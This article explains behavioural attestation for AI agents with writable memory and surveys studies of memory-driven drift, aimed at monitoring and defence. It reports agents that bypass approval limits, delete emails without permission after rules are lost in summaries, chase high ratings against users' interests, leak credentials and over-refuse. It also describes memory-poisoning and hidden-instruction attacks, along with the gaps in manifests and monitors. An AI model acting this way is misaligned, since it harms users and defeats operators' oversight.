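# Behavioural attestation of deployed AI agents that write their own memory

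## What behavioural attestation is and why agent memory calls for it

Behavioural attestation means checking repeatedly, during live use, that an AI agent still behaves within the limits its operator approved. Each check produces a dated statement, backed by fresh evidence, that other people can examine and rely on. The name comes from computer security, where attestation lets a machine prove to a remote party which software it is running. A behavioural version entered security guidance in December 2025, when companies were giving agents credentials, payment tools and memory that carries over from day to day.

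A single test before release cannot establish how an agent that writes its own memory will behave later. Its notes to itself can lead it to act differently in June from how it acted under test in March, even with the same model, instructions and tools.

### Agents and the memory they write

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a task, plans a step and requests an action through a tool, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. Ordinary software called the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the task ends.

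The model keeps nothing between sessions. Everything it needs for the current job must be in its context window, the text it can read at one time, and each new session starts with a new window. Writable memory is text or records outside the model that the agent can add to or change, and that the harness feeds back in later sessions. The memory state is the full contents of that memory at one moment, which an operator can copy and restore like any other data.

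Several things can trigger a write to memory. The model may call a "save" tool because a user asked it to remember something, or because a fact looked useful. The harness may force a write, for instance by having the model summarise the conversation when the context window is nearly full. Some agents also review a finished task and store the procedure that worked.

How the harness retrieves a memory entry depends on where the entry is stored. It usually loads a plain-text notes file whole at the start of a session, so one bad line can affect every task. A vector store keeps each entry with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The harness converts the new task into numbers the same way and fetches the few closest entries, so an entry can go unread for weeks until a similar task arrives. Summaries stand in for longer text, so any details the model left out are lost. Learned skills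 are written procedures or small programs. The agent sees a list of their names and opens one that seems to fit.

By any of these routes, the entry ends up as text in the context window, beside the operator's instructions and the user's request. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around agents, attributes two dangers to this design. Hostile instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent, because the text in its context shapes its behaviour, and a corrupted memory can carry the damage into later tasks and to other agents. The model has no hard internal barrier between a remembered sentence and an order from the operator, although training makes it favour the order most of the time.

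This can also happen without an attacker. In an invented example, a company runs an agent that pays suppliers' invoices, with instructions to ask a manager before paying anything over £500. Over two months the manager approves thirty invoices in a row from a supplier called Northgate, and the agent saves a note that Northgate invoices are always approved, which is true at the time. In a later session the harness retrieves the note along with a £2,000 Northgate invoice, and the agent pays without asking.

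### Change without a release

In words, the dependence fits on one line:

behaviour = f(model, instructions, tools, input, memory state)

A model's output varies from run to run, so a more exact version uses probabilities:

aₜ ~ P( · | M, I, T, xₜ, Sₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action at time t, M is the model, I the instructions, T the tools, xₜ the input and Sₜ the memory state. The sign ~ means that the action is drawn from the probability distribution on the right. After the action, the memory state becomes Sₜ₊₁ = W(Sₜ, xₜ, aₜ), where W is whatever process that agent uses to write its memory.

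The operator ships M, I and T, and a new version of any of them normally goes through a release, with a review, tests and a version number. Inputs vary, but they come from outside the system, and a tester can hold them fixed by giving the agent the same task twice. Memory is as much a part of the system as the instructions are, but it changes during ordinary work without a release. Tests in staging, the last test environment before deployment, built to resemble live use, therefore give evidence about the agent with its starting memory S₀, while customers deal with the agent that has Sₜ.

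Let q(S) be the share of invoices over £500 that the invoice agent pays without asking when its memory state is S, and suppose the company approved the agent on condition that q stays at or below 0.1%. The staging tests support q(S₀) ≤ 0.001, where S₀ is the memory state at testing. The company needs to know whether q(Sₜ) ≤ 0.001 for the current state Sₜ, and it can infer this from the staging tests only by assuming that nothing the agent has written since then makes a difference. Behavioural attestation replaces that assumption with a measurement of q(Sₜ).

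The split between memory and everything else has exceptions. A company that rents its model over the internet may receive a changed M without asking for it. Velida pins the model to a fixed version for this reason in *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, a developer's account of applying security guidance to a health-data assistant. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) cites Continual Harness, a system that lets an agent refine its own prompt, skills and memory as it runs. Such text is best counted as part of S, whatever file it is in, because the agent can change it.

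An operator can also avoid the problem by wiping the memory after every session, which returns S to S₀ each time. But an agent usually has a memory so that it can learn from its work, and wiping the memory prevents this.

### From attesting code to attesting behaviour

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has an architecture for remote attestation that defines a set of roles. The attester is the machine being checked. As it starts up, it computes a hash (a short number that changes if anyone alters the software) for each piece of software it loads. A protected chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed list is the evidence. The verifier checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of approved software and issues a result. The relying party, for example a company network that admits or refuses laptops, acts on the result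 without inspecting the laptop.

Evidence must also be fresh. Otherwise, a laptop that picked up a virus on Tuesday could send Monday's clean list. Verifiers often prevent this by first sending a random number that the chip must sign along with the fingerprints, so they can reject an old list.

The same roles apply when attesting an agent's behaviour, but the comparison is harder. A software fingerprint either matches or doesn't, whereas an agent may take different routes through the same task. The verifier therefore needs a baseline, meaning the recorded distribution of the approved agent's normal behaviour, and a tolerance around it. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of research on validating agents: testers have to characterise acceptable variation as well as exact repeatability. Behavioural tests also cover less than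 a fingerprint, which takes in every bit of a program. They only sample behaviour, so an agent that has handled a hundred invoices correctly might still mishandle the next one. And because an agent's account of its own conduct isn't reliable evidence, someone else has to set the tasks and record what it did.

An operator can easily fingerprint an agent's memory but learns little from doing so. The memory is supposed to change, so its fingerprint will differ from the approved one within hours, and the mismatch looks the same whether the agent has noted a supplier's new address or stopped asking for approval. The fingerprint is still useful as a label that ties a test result to the memory state the testers examined.

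Without that tie, freshness loses much of its meaning. Shajari requires two things of any piece of evidence e before it can support a claim at time t:

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the condition of the system and its surroundings at that time. A test report from an hour ago, with a genuine signature, may describe a memory state that no longer exists. It would be valid and would no longer apply. The random number in machine attestation proves that evidence is recent, and for an agent that writes to memory every few minutes recency alone is not enough. The operator has to decide how much new memory a result can outlive.

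Some work already applies attestation to agents. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft and so not yet a standard, uses the attestation architecture to produce evidence of how a system recorded an agent's conversations. One of its goals is to help others detect unauthorised tool calls, or an agent that performs differently under evaluation and in deployment. The attestation covers only the record. Judging whether the recorded conduct still fits what the operator approved is a separate step that requires a baseline.

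### What the usual controls leave open

The day after the invoice agent paid Northgate, authentication, which establishes which agent is connecting, still succeeds because the agent's credentials haven't changed. Authorisation establishes what the agent may use, and it may use the payment tool. The log records the payment accurately, but nobody can learn anything from the entry until they compare it with how the agent used to handle such invoices. Ordinary monitoring checks for errors, slow responses and breaches of rules written in advance.

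The company could have prevented this payment by programming the payment tool to refuse any sum over £500 without a manager's approval. Operators should build in any limit that can be written as a rule like this, rather than leave it to the agent's judgement. But much of what people approve an agent for can't be written as a rule, including how it weighs conflicting evidence, when it admits doubt and when it hands a case to a human. *Rogue agents*, a training course from the security company Snyk, describes a related weakness of rule-based controls, which is that they check each action in isolation, while the harm may lie in a pattern of actions that each look reasonable.

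One-off evaluation comes closest to attestation because it tests behaviour, but it tests S₀, often with no history. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of attacks through agents' memory, discusses this limitation in AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. AgentDojo plants its attacks in data that a tool returns during a single task, so it doesn't test whether an agent saves an instruction in one session and follows it in another. *Bad Memory* compares this to the difference between reflected and stored attacks in web security. In a reflected attack, malicious content takes effect when the system fetches it for a particular request. In a stored attack, the content sits in the site's database and affects every later visit that loads it, as a poisoned memory entry does.

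### How the idea took shape

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. The last entry is rogue agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Among the countermeasures, OWASP asks for "periodic behavioral attestation: challenge tasks, signed bill of materials for prompts and tools" (quoted in Velida) and short-lived credentials for each run. It also asks that any agent an operator has pulled from service pass a new attestation and get a human's approval before it returns.

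A challenge task is a prepared task for which the operator knows how the agent should behave. Velida describes one for the health assistant. The tester asks which medication to take, then checks that the assistant refers the user to a healthcare provider, that it calls no tools, and that the fingerprint of its instructions matches the approved one. This test is still only a sketch, and Velida lists runtime attestation among the things the project lacks.

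None of the seven rogue-agent guidelines that Velida reproduces mentions memory. OWASP treats memory poisoning as a separate risk, one that Sotiropoulos and colleagues say reshaped agents' behaviour long after the first interaction. A 2026 essay published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, links this risk to rogue agents. In its opening scenario, a research agent passes review and receives its credentials. Six weeks later, it sends more of its queries through secondary search services, sounds certain where it used to express doubt, and leaves out conflicting evidence. The change built up through accumulated context and memory, without an attacker or a change of model. Authentication establishes which workload this is, and authorisation determines what it may access. The essay adds the question of whether the agent still behaves "like the system that earned that access".

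The essay proposes making an agent's access depend on its current behaviour, in steps. A small shift in behaviour leads to closer monitoring or human review of risky actions, a larger one to restricted access to sensitive systems, and a severe one to suspension until someone has investigated. The essay acknowledges that some drift is legitimate adaptation.

The essay's argument is stronger than its evidence. Its one real case is Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic put an AI system in charge of retail operations. By the essay's account, unsanctioned discounts increased and the system came to accept less and less plausible claims of authority. There are no figures or baseline, so a reader cannot tell how much the system got worse and how much it was gullible from the start. The essay's method also compares live operations with the baseline over a moving window, but live operations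 change whenever customers do. In the formula's terms, a shift in behaviour may come from xₜ as easily as from Sₜ. OWASP's challenge tasks avoid this problem by holding the input fixed, but they measure only the behaviour that somebody thought to prepare a task for.

By July 2026 the principle had wider backing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents that lists "runtime assurance" among its ten principles. Under this principle, an agent's accumulated state and actions should continue to satisfy the properties its developers validated, and the operator should be able to tell whether the agent has drifted, early enough to correct it. The companion report advises developers to vet new information before it enters long-term memory and to keep checkpoints they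 can roll back to. It adds that drift detection must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. These recommendations reflect agreement about what operators should do and come with examples of industry practice, but the report does not test whether they work.

### The parts of a programme

Put together, these proposals imply a programme with roughly the following steps.

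1. Before deployment, the operator writes down behavioural claims, which are measurable statements about what the agent does, each with a tolerance and a range of conditions. The operator also signs a manifest that lists the approved model version, instructions, tools, permissions and starting memory.
2. In staging, testers give the agent a set of probes, prepared tasks that each measure one behaviour. They run every probe many times and record the spread of results as the baseline.
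3. Once the agent is live, they repeat the probes against its current memory state and compare the results with the baseline.
4. If they find drift, a lasting change away from the baseline, they trace it to particular memory entries and decide whether to remove those entries, restore an earlier state or approve the new behaviour.
5. The verifier issues a signed result that relying parties can check, and the agent's access depends on it.

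Published work covers the individual steps far better than the full sequence. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that OWASP recommends memory validation with rollback, signed manifests and behavioural monitoring as separate controls. Shajari built and tested a system close to the last step in the sequence. It narrows an agent's permissions when the evidence behind them stops applying and restores them when new evidence arrives. In simulated trading scenarios, a local gateway in front of the broker rejected orders that rested on an outdated authorisation. The system relies on other sources for its evidence about behaviour, and the tests cover only trading.

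Mirto and colleagues give the best measure of the gap. They screened 4,767 records and kept 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. Of these, 105 deal mainly with evaluating behaviour and 14 with temporal validity, which is whether evidence gathered at one time still holds later. The methods an operator would have to combine are spread across five partly disconnected literatures: software testing, agent evaluation, the validation of cyber-physical systems such as vehicles and industrial plant, runtime assurance, and regulation. The counts don't measure the quality of the papers, and only one reviewer screened the records. The search covered work up to March 2026, so newer work may have narrowed the gap. Companies may also be running programmes they have not described publicly.

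## How memory changes an agent's behaviour after approval

An attestation programme has something to detect only if agents change after approval. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether they do by letting an agent work and save what it learned, then giving it a fixed set of tests. The model stayed the same throughout. Behaviour usually got worse, but it is harder to say by how much, because some of the largest figures come from tests that researchers selected to bring out the problem.

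### Lessons from harmless work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into written strategies and reads them before new tasks. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds fixing software bugs from a public benchmark. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, once with no memory and once with its strategies in the context window. With the strategies in context, refusals fell from 99.4% of requests to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of requests in that condition were neither refused nor successful.

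The comparison covers only one model, measured twice. It can't show when the change began, or whether the cause was the content of the strategies or the extra length they added to the prompt.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two memory designs. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of tasks and does not change after that. ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons from the agent's successes and failures as it works. In the main experiments, every memory came from harmless tasks on test websites or in a simulated household, and the agent retrieved three entries at each step.

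With the frozen memory, attack success rose in all 21 combinations of model and safety benchmark. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, the attack success rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rise is only six tasks, which could be due to chance, so the rise in all 21 combinations is better evidence than any single result. On Agent-SafetyBench, the rises were smaller, between 1.8 and 6.7 percentage points.

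The researchers repeated the safety tests after every 10 or 20 tasks as the memory grew. Attack success rates rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 steps. A tester could easily mistake such a small, gradual rise for normal variation.

Zhao and colleagues removed the retrieved lessons and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount, to separate the effect of the lessons' content from the effect of their length. The table gives attack success rates on BrowserART.

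| Model | Before | With saved lessons | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The lessons clearly caused the harm here, but the control is a little too favourable. Its added text expanded the agent's instructions with further details and constraints instead of neutral filler, which may have made the agents more careful. On the household tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from a starting 30.1% to 26.8% with the longer instructions.

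Annotators read the cases in which lessons from harmless work turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the saved lesson described how to do something, such as light a fire or open an object and place something inside, and the agent applied it where it should have declined. In a minority of cases, including 39% of the household cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lesson mainly taught the agent the correct output format. The agent had been no safer before these lessons, because it had failed to finish the harmful task through lack of skill. A tester who counts every unfinished harmful task as good behaviour will therefore record an improvement in competence as a loss of safety.

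### Learning to please the score

Shao and colleagues also studied agents that store their past actions together with the ratings those actions earned. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a ready-made history and a new request, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated whatever had scored well in the past, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe response. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the 60% figure measures how readily models follow a misleading record, but not how often real work produces one.

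A second test let the history build up on its own. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and after every ten rounds the researchers ran the same kind of check with ten test queries. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating for it, and come to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. The exact shape of the collapse is uncertain, because with only ten queries one changed answer moves the result by ten points. The refund is still a plausible and specific cause, and it resembles the invoice agent's note about Northgate in that a true record of what had worked became a rule.

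The researchers told the agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves. This simple remedy helped only partly, lowering the coding agent's attack success from 20.6% to 13.1% and the average rate of unsafe score-pleasing from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Misalignment from the update process

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, a benchmark released in September, call this kind of failure endogenous misalignment. The agent's own updates, made under ordinary pressure from users and feedback, leave it less safe than before, without an attacker. They write A₀ for the agent before any updates and A_K for the same agent after K updates. J(A; Q) is the expected share of tasks, drawn from a distribution Q, on which agent A respects the safety constraint attached to the task. Misalignment has emerged when

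J(A_K; Q) < J(A₀; Q)

Both sides use the same Q, so a change in what customers ask for doesn't count. Any fall satisfies the definition, so an operator has to decide separately how large a fall matters.

The benchmark has a personal assistant work with 89 files of a fictional user's emails, calendars, finances and health records. Each of its 48 sequences has five tasks that reward a habit, such as being thorough or quick, followed by five tests of whether the agent still follows the habit in a setting where it does harm. During the first five tasks, the agent may rewrite one part of its setup: its standing policies, its memory handling, or its tools and skills. All three count as part of the memory state S.

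The agents ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The updates raised completion of the test tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%. But the updated agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while copies that could not update failed none.

The unchanged copies show zero failures because an automated search rewrote the test tasks to find versions that the updated agent failed and the unchanged copy passed. A fairer count includes every version the search tried. Of those 3,435 versions, the updated agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the unchanged copies failed 833 (24%). This count is still skewed towards failures, because the search was looking for them. SEABench is good evidence that self-made updates cause failures and make them more frequent, but neither pair of figures estimates how often a deployed agent fails.

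Changes to tools and skills did the most harm, leading to failures in 55.8% of tests. In one case, an agent built a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. Changes to memory handling led to failures in 37.1% of tests, often because the agent had lost track of when or where a piece of information applied. The failure rate ranged from 18.8% for Grok 4.3 to 70.0% for Kimi K2.5, which also judged all the results, including its own. The comparison attributes failures to the update process as a whole, so finding the responsible entry takes further work.

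### Patterns a programme has to catch

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies drift by what has gone wrong. Stored facts can lose detail through repeated summarising, a poor workaround can become an established procedure, or accumulated bias can lead the agent to depart from its original instructions. These categories help with repairs, but how the change happens matters more for detection. The experiments contain four patterns: gradual change, sudden change, the loss of a rule in a summary, and entries that stay inactive until a topic comes up.

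The most careful study of gradual change is *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran office assistants with eight memory designs through about 4,000 harmless interactions at a simulated medical practice and as many at a university registrar. Every 200 interactions, they copied the memory and gave the agent the same 40 tasks, without letting it save anything. They counted a violation only if the agent avoided it without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. In designs that search widely through old material, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50%. The upward trend mostly remained when the interactions were shuffled, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. These rates are for tasks chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot; randomly chosen tasks showed the same upward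 trend at lower rates.

The same researchers ran an agent with memory on a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company, covering the period before its collapse. Violations increased over time, but they also increased for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. Someone monitoring only the agent with memory would have attributed the whole increase to its memory.

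An agent's behaviour can change suddenly, as the refund agent's had by round 60. It would have passed every check until a few rounds earlier, and no trend in the results would have predicted the change. How soon a programme detects a sudden change depends almost entirely on how often it tests.

An agent can also lose a safety rule when it summarises its history. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this after a reported incident in which an agent deleted someone's emails. The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Before its history was summarised, the agent obeyed in all 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had lost the instruction.

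Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found much the same across seven models from different developers. None broke a rule while it was in their context, but after the context was summarised once, they broke it in 30% of trials. In a check on five of the models, violations occurred only where the summary had omitted the rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules and by 6 for general safety norms. For one company rule, a spending limit much like the invoice agent's, they rose by 43 points. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and allowing 300 words instead of 15 cut violations from 28% to 7%.

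*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on long programming jobs that came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary had lost about one rule and the tenth about two, although the summarising prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule stays lost. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain why they started. Summaries of real coding sessions lost less. They kept 81% of users' constraints, though they lost more than a third of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone.

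An agent can lose a rule through failed retrieval as well as through summarising. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes "functional forgetting", in which an old entry remains in the store but ranks too low in searches for the agent to retrieve it. The entry's fingerprint would still match because its text hasn't changed.

In the last pattern, a memory entry has no effect until a related topic comes up. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that stores notes on one diabetic patient and, months later, uses them in a reply to another. The notes were accurate, and no test that left out diabetes would have exposed the problem. Similarly, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* that memories of a user's impatience or thrift changed the settings agents chose for tools in situations where those traits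 were irrelevant. In scenarios the researchers had refined to provoke the effect, the settings got worse in 38% to 83% of cases across eight models, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. Outsiders can also plant entries, and *DriftGuard* (2026) cites attacks whose entries stay inactive until a later session.

### Project Vend

Project Vend, the O'Reilly essay's only real case of drift, is weaker evidence than the experiments above. Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of June 2025 describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent had writable memory in the form of a tool for keeping notes, such as balances and projected cash flow, so memory could have contributed to the drift.

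But the customers were Anthropic employees who chatted with the agent over Slack. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that mischievous staff "goaded" it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The inputs xₜ were therefore adversarial, if playfully so, and an agent with blank notes might have given in just as readily. Showing that memory was responsible would require sending the same requests to two copies of the agent, one with the month's notes and one without. Vend was a free-form experiment and included no such comparison.

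Vend, Anthropic's AI-run shop, is a good illustration of an agent yielding to social pressure, but it is unproven as a case of memory drift. Later events don't settle the question either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools made the shop profitable, while manipulation by people remained a problem.

### Where memory did little harm, and in which models

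Memory doesn't always make an agent less safe. In the office-assistant tests, a design that recalled only recent exchanges stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, however much history built up. In Chen's tests, violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which the harness did not summarise. Even without that protection, GLM-5.1 broke no rules after summarising, and Gemini 3.5 Flash broke them in 4% of trials. GLM-5.1's result was due to the summaries it wrote. When Chen gave it summaries written by a DeepSeek model, it broke company rules in 53% of trials.

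What an agent stores in memory can also make it more cautious. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store refusals of harmful requests alongside their ordinary lessons, attack success rose much less, but the agents also began refusing harmless requests. An operator would have to count that as drift too. In SEABench, only the updated agent failed on 514 task versions, and only the unchanged copy failed on 242. An update may have helped in some of the 242, though chance variation between runs would also produce some. None of these studies found that accumulated memory made an agent safer overall than the same agent without it.

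Another reason to treat the numbers with care is that none of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Most of the models that Shao, Zhao and their colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues relied mainly on small open-weight models. Newer and larger models tend to change less. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest failure rate in SEABench, at 30%. But greater ability doesn't guarantee that a model will change less, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models in the score-pleasing test and was the most easily misled.

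Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested recent models as developers' assistants that keep their memory in plain text files. They filled the files with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of routine, unrelated work and checked whether the agent exposed passwords and other credentials during 20 ordinary tasks. Exposure increased with memory in all seven combinations of model and agent software. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 10% on one platform and reached 30% on the other. The effect therefore has the same direction in models released since the first studies, but its size depends on the model, the memory design and the software around them, so an operator can't rely on a figure measured on someone else's agent.

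## Defining what is approved before deployment

Figures measured on other agents don't carry over, so an operator has to test its own agent and compare the results with a reference. The operator writes this reference before deployment, as a manifest of the agent's components and a set of behavioural claims.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to decide refund requests. The shop's policy allows a refund within 30 days if the goods are faulty or unused. The agent reads each request, looks up the order, then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to staff. After each case, it writes a note for its own later use. The shop approves the agent based on the claim that it grants refunds outside policy in at most 5% of a set of deliberately hard cases.

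### The manifest

The first entry is the exact model release, not just the product name. The second is the full text of the instructions, including any wording the harness puts around memory entries, because telling agents to treat memories only as references changed their behaviour in experiments by Shao and colleagues.

The manifest should record each tool's name, interface, access requirements and declared side effects, with a version number. *ToolContractGate* (2026) points out that an operator may approve a tool's name while the other details go on changing. A supplier can also change what a tool does without changing its description, and comparing descriptions will miss this. For tools the shop runs itself, the shop can add a hash of the code to the manifest.

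Permissions cover what the agent may do and how independently. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a compliance agent that may flag a suspicious transaction but may not approve a loan. It also describes four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts alone and reports afterwards. The refund agent is at the third level, where an agent acts within set limits and hands over cases it is unsure about.

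The last three entries concern memory. Retrieval settings fix how many notes the harness fetches for each case and how it ranks them. If the shop raises the number from three to ten, the agent may behave differently even if no note has changed. Memory-writing rules state when the agent writes, what it may record, who else can add entries and how the harness makes summaries. Summary length alone can matter a great deal, as Chen's tests showed. The starting memory state is a complete copy of what the agent remembers on its first day, with a hash. It is the only entry the operator expects to go out of date.

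### What a matching manifest proves

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured what an operator gains by comparing an agent's components with approved values. They simulated a group of organisations whose agents handle student records, and ran 14 kinds of attack against five small or older models. Before a model runs, software outside it checks the model, one pinned tool and a hash of the instructions against the values recorded at set-up.

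With the comparison, the system stopped every attack that swapped the model, altered the instructions or poisoned a tool, the attacks it was designed for. Without the comparison, the system stopped 81% of the attacks that poisoned a tool and 27% of those that altered the instructions. It never stopped a model swap, because the substitute did the agent's job. However, the values used in the comparison come from the machine that hosts the agent, so a compromised host could report the approved values while running something else.

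The comparison does not include memory. In the earlier formula, a match supports the claim that M, I and T are the approved ones, but it does not limit what Sₜ can be. The refund agent would still match after it began refunding everyone who complained twice.

Text can change an agent's behaviour while its components stay the same. In one attack, Nguyen and Husain hid an instruction in notes that an agent read as part of its work. The system stopped this attack 51% of the time with no defences and 52% with all of them, and the result depended almost entirely on the model. The notes were ordinary records, not the agent's own memory, but both end up in the context window.

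### Writing a behavioural claim

A claim that someone else can test has five parts. For the refund agent they might read as follows.

| Part | Refund claim |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Granting a refund that the written policy forbids |
| Conditions | The other components match the manifest, the agent has its current memory, the order database is correct, and the cases come from the fixed set of hard cases |
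| Measure | Share of cases in which the payment record shows such a refund |
| Tolerance | At most 5% |
| Consequence | The agent may only suggest refunds, for staff to approve, until someone has found the cause |

Let r(S) be the probability that the agent grants a forbidden refund on a case drawn from the hard set when its memory state is S. The claim is that r(Sₜ) ≤ 0.05 for every state Sₜ the agent reaches while the approval lasts. This limit applies to the underlying rate. The rate measured in a single round of tests will be somewhat above or below the underlying rate by chance, and the baseline has to establish by how much.

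The limit also doesn't predict losses. If one real request in fifty is as hard as the test cases, and the agent handles all the others correctly, an r of 5% means it wrongly refunds one request in a thousand. The shop uses hard cases because a habit the agent picks up from the notes is likely to show there first.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar contract for company agents, and defines acceptable outcomes as a class instead of a single correct answer or sequence of tool calls. That suits the refund agent, which may refuse a doubtful request or pass it to staff. But a single tolerance shouldn't cover too many behaviours. Tuan and Sanyal approve an agent that passes 95% of all its test scenarios and send one that passes 80% to 95% to a human reviewer. Under that rule, an agent could fail every case about late returns and still be approved, if those cases made up no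 more than 5% of the total.

The conditions should be defined as carefully as the number. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives a similar example in which the agent must keep refunds within the authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid information about that limit. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) explains that the guarantee is empty if an assumption like this fails. A wrong date in the order database would therefore make a test case void. The shop should count and publish its void cases, because otherwise it could dismiss any failure as a void case.

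The payment record is a better measure than the agent's own report of what it did, and ordinary software can read it. Some behaviours, such as tact, need a judge, and operators often use another language model for this. The judge should at least run on a different model from the agent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested two-agent teams and found that when both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. The study didn't test judges, but a judge may well overlook the mistakes of an agent that runs on the same model.

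### Hard rules and tolerated rates

The shop can tolerate a few wrong refunds, but the agent must never send money to an account other than the one that paid for the order. Testing gives only weak evidence that the agent will always follow such a rule, since 300 tests without a violation are still consistent with a true violation rate of about 1%.

Like the invoice agent's £500 limit, this rule belongs in software outside the model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks constraints by how firmly a program enforces them. The weakest exist only in the prompt, stronger ones are checked by code, and the strongest limit what the model is able to do. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction only makes a violation less likely, while access control prevents an action outright but usually ignores earlier steps. For example, reading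 a customer database and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the data.

A gate in front of the tools can also take earlier steps into account. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that its gate keeps to a contract for any sequence of tool calls the agent requests, provided the proof's assumptions hold in every state the system can reach. The agent's notes cannot weaken a rule enforced this way. Later checks only need to confirm that the gate is still in place and working.

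Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, gives a formal version of both kinds of requirement. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract. A soft constraint, such as a professional tone, may fail briefly if the agent recovers in time. Let H(t) and F(t) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that the agent meets at step t. An agent satisfies the contract over a session of T steps if, given that the starting conditions hold,

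P[H(t) = 1 at every step from 0 to T] ≥ p

P[whenever F(t) < 1 − δ, F returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps] ≥ p

Here p is the required probability, δ is the tolerated shortfall and k is the time allowed for recovery. The refund claim fits the first condition if each hard case is treated as one session, the hard constraint is "no forbidden refund" and p = 0.95. The second condition would be a poor fit because the agent can't take back a payment by correcting itself two steps later.

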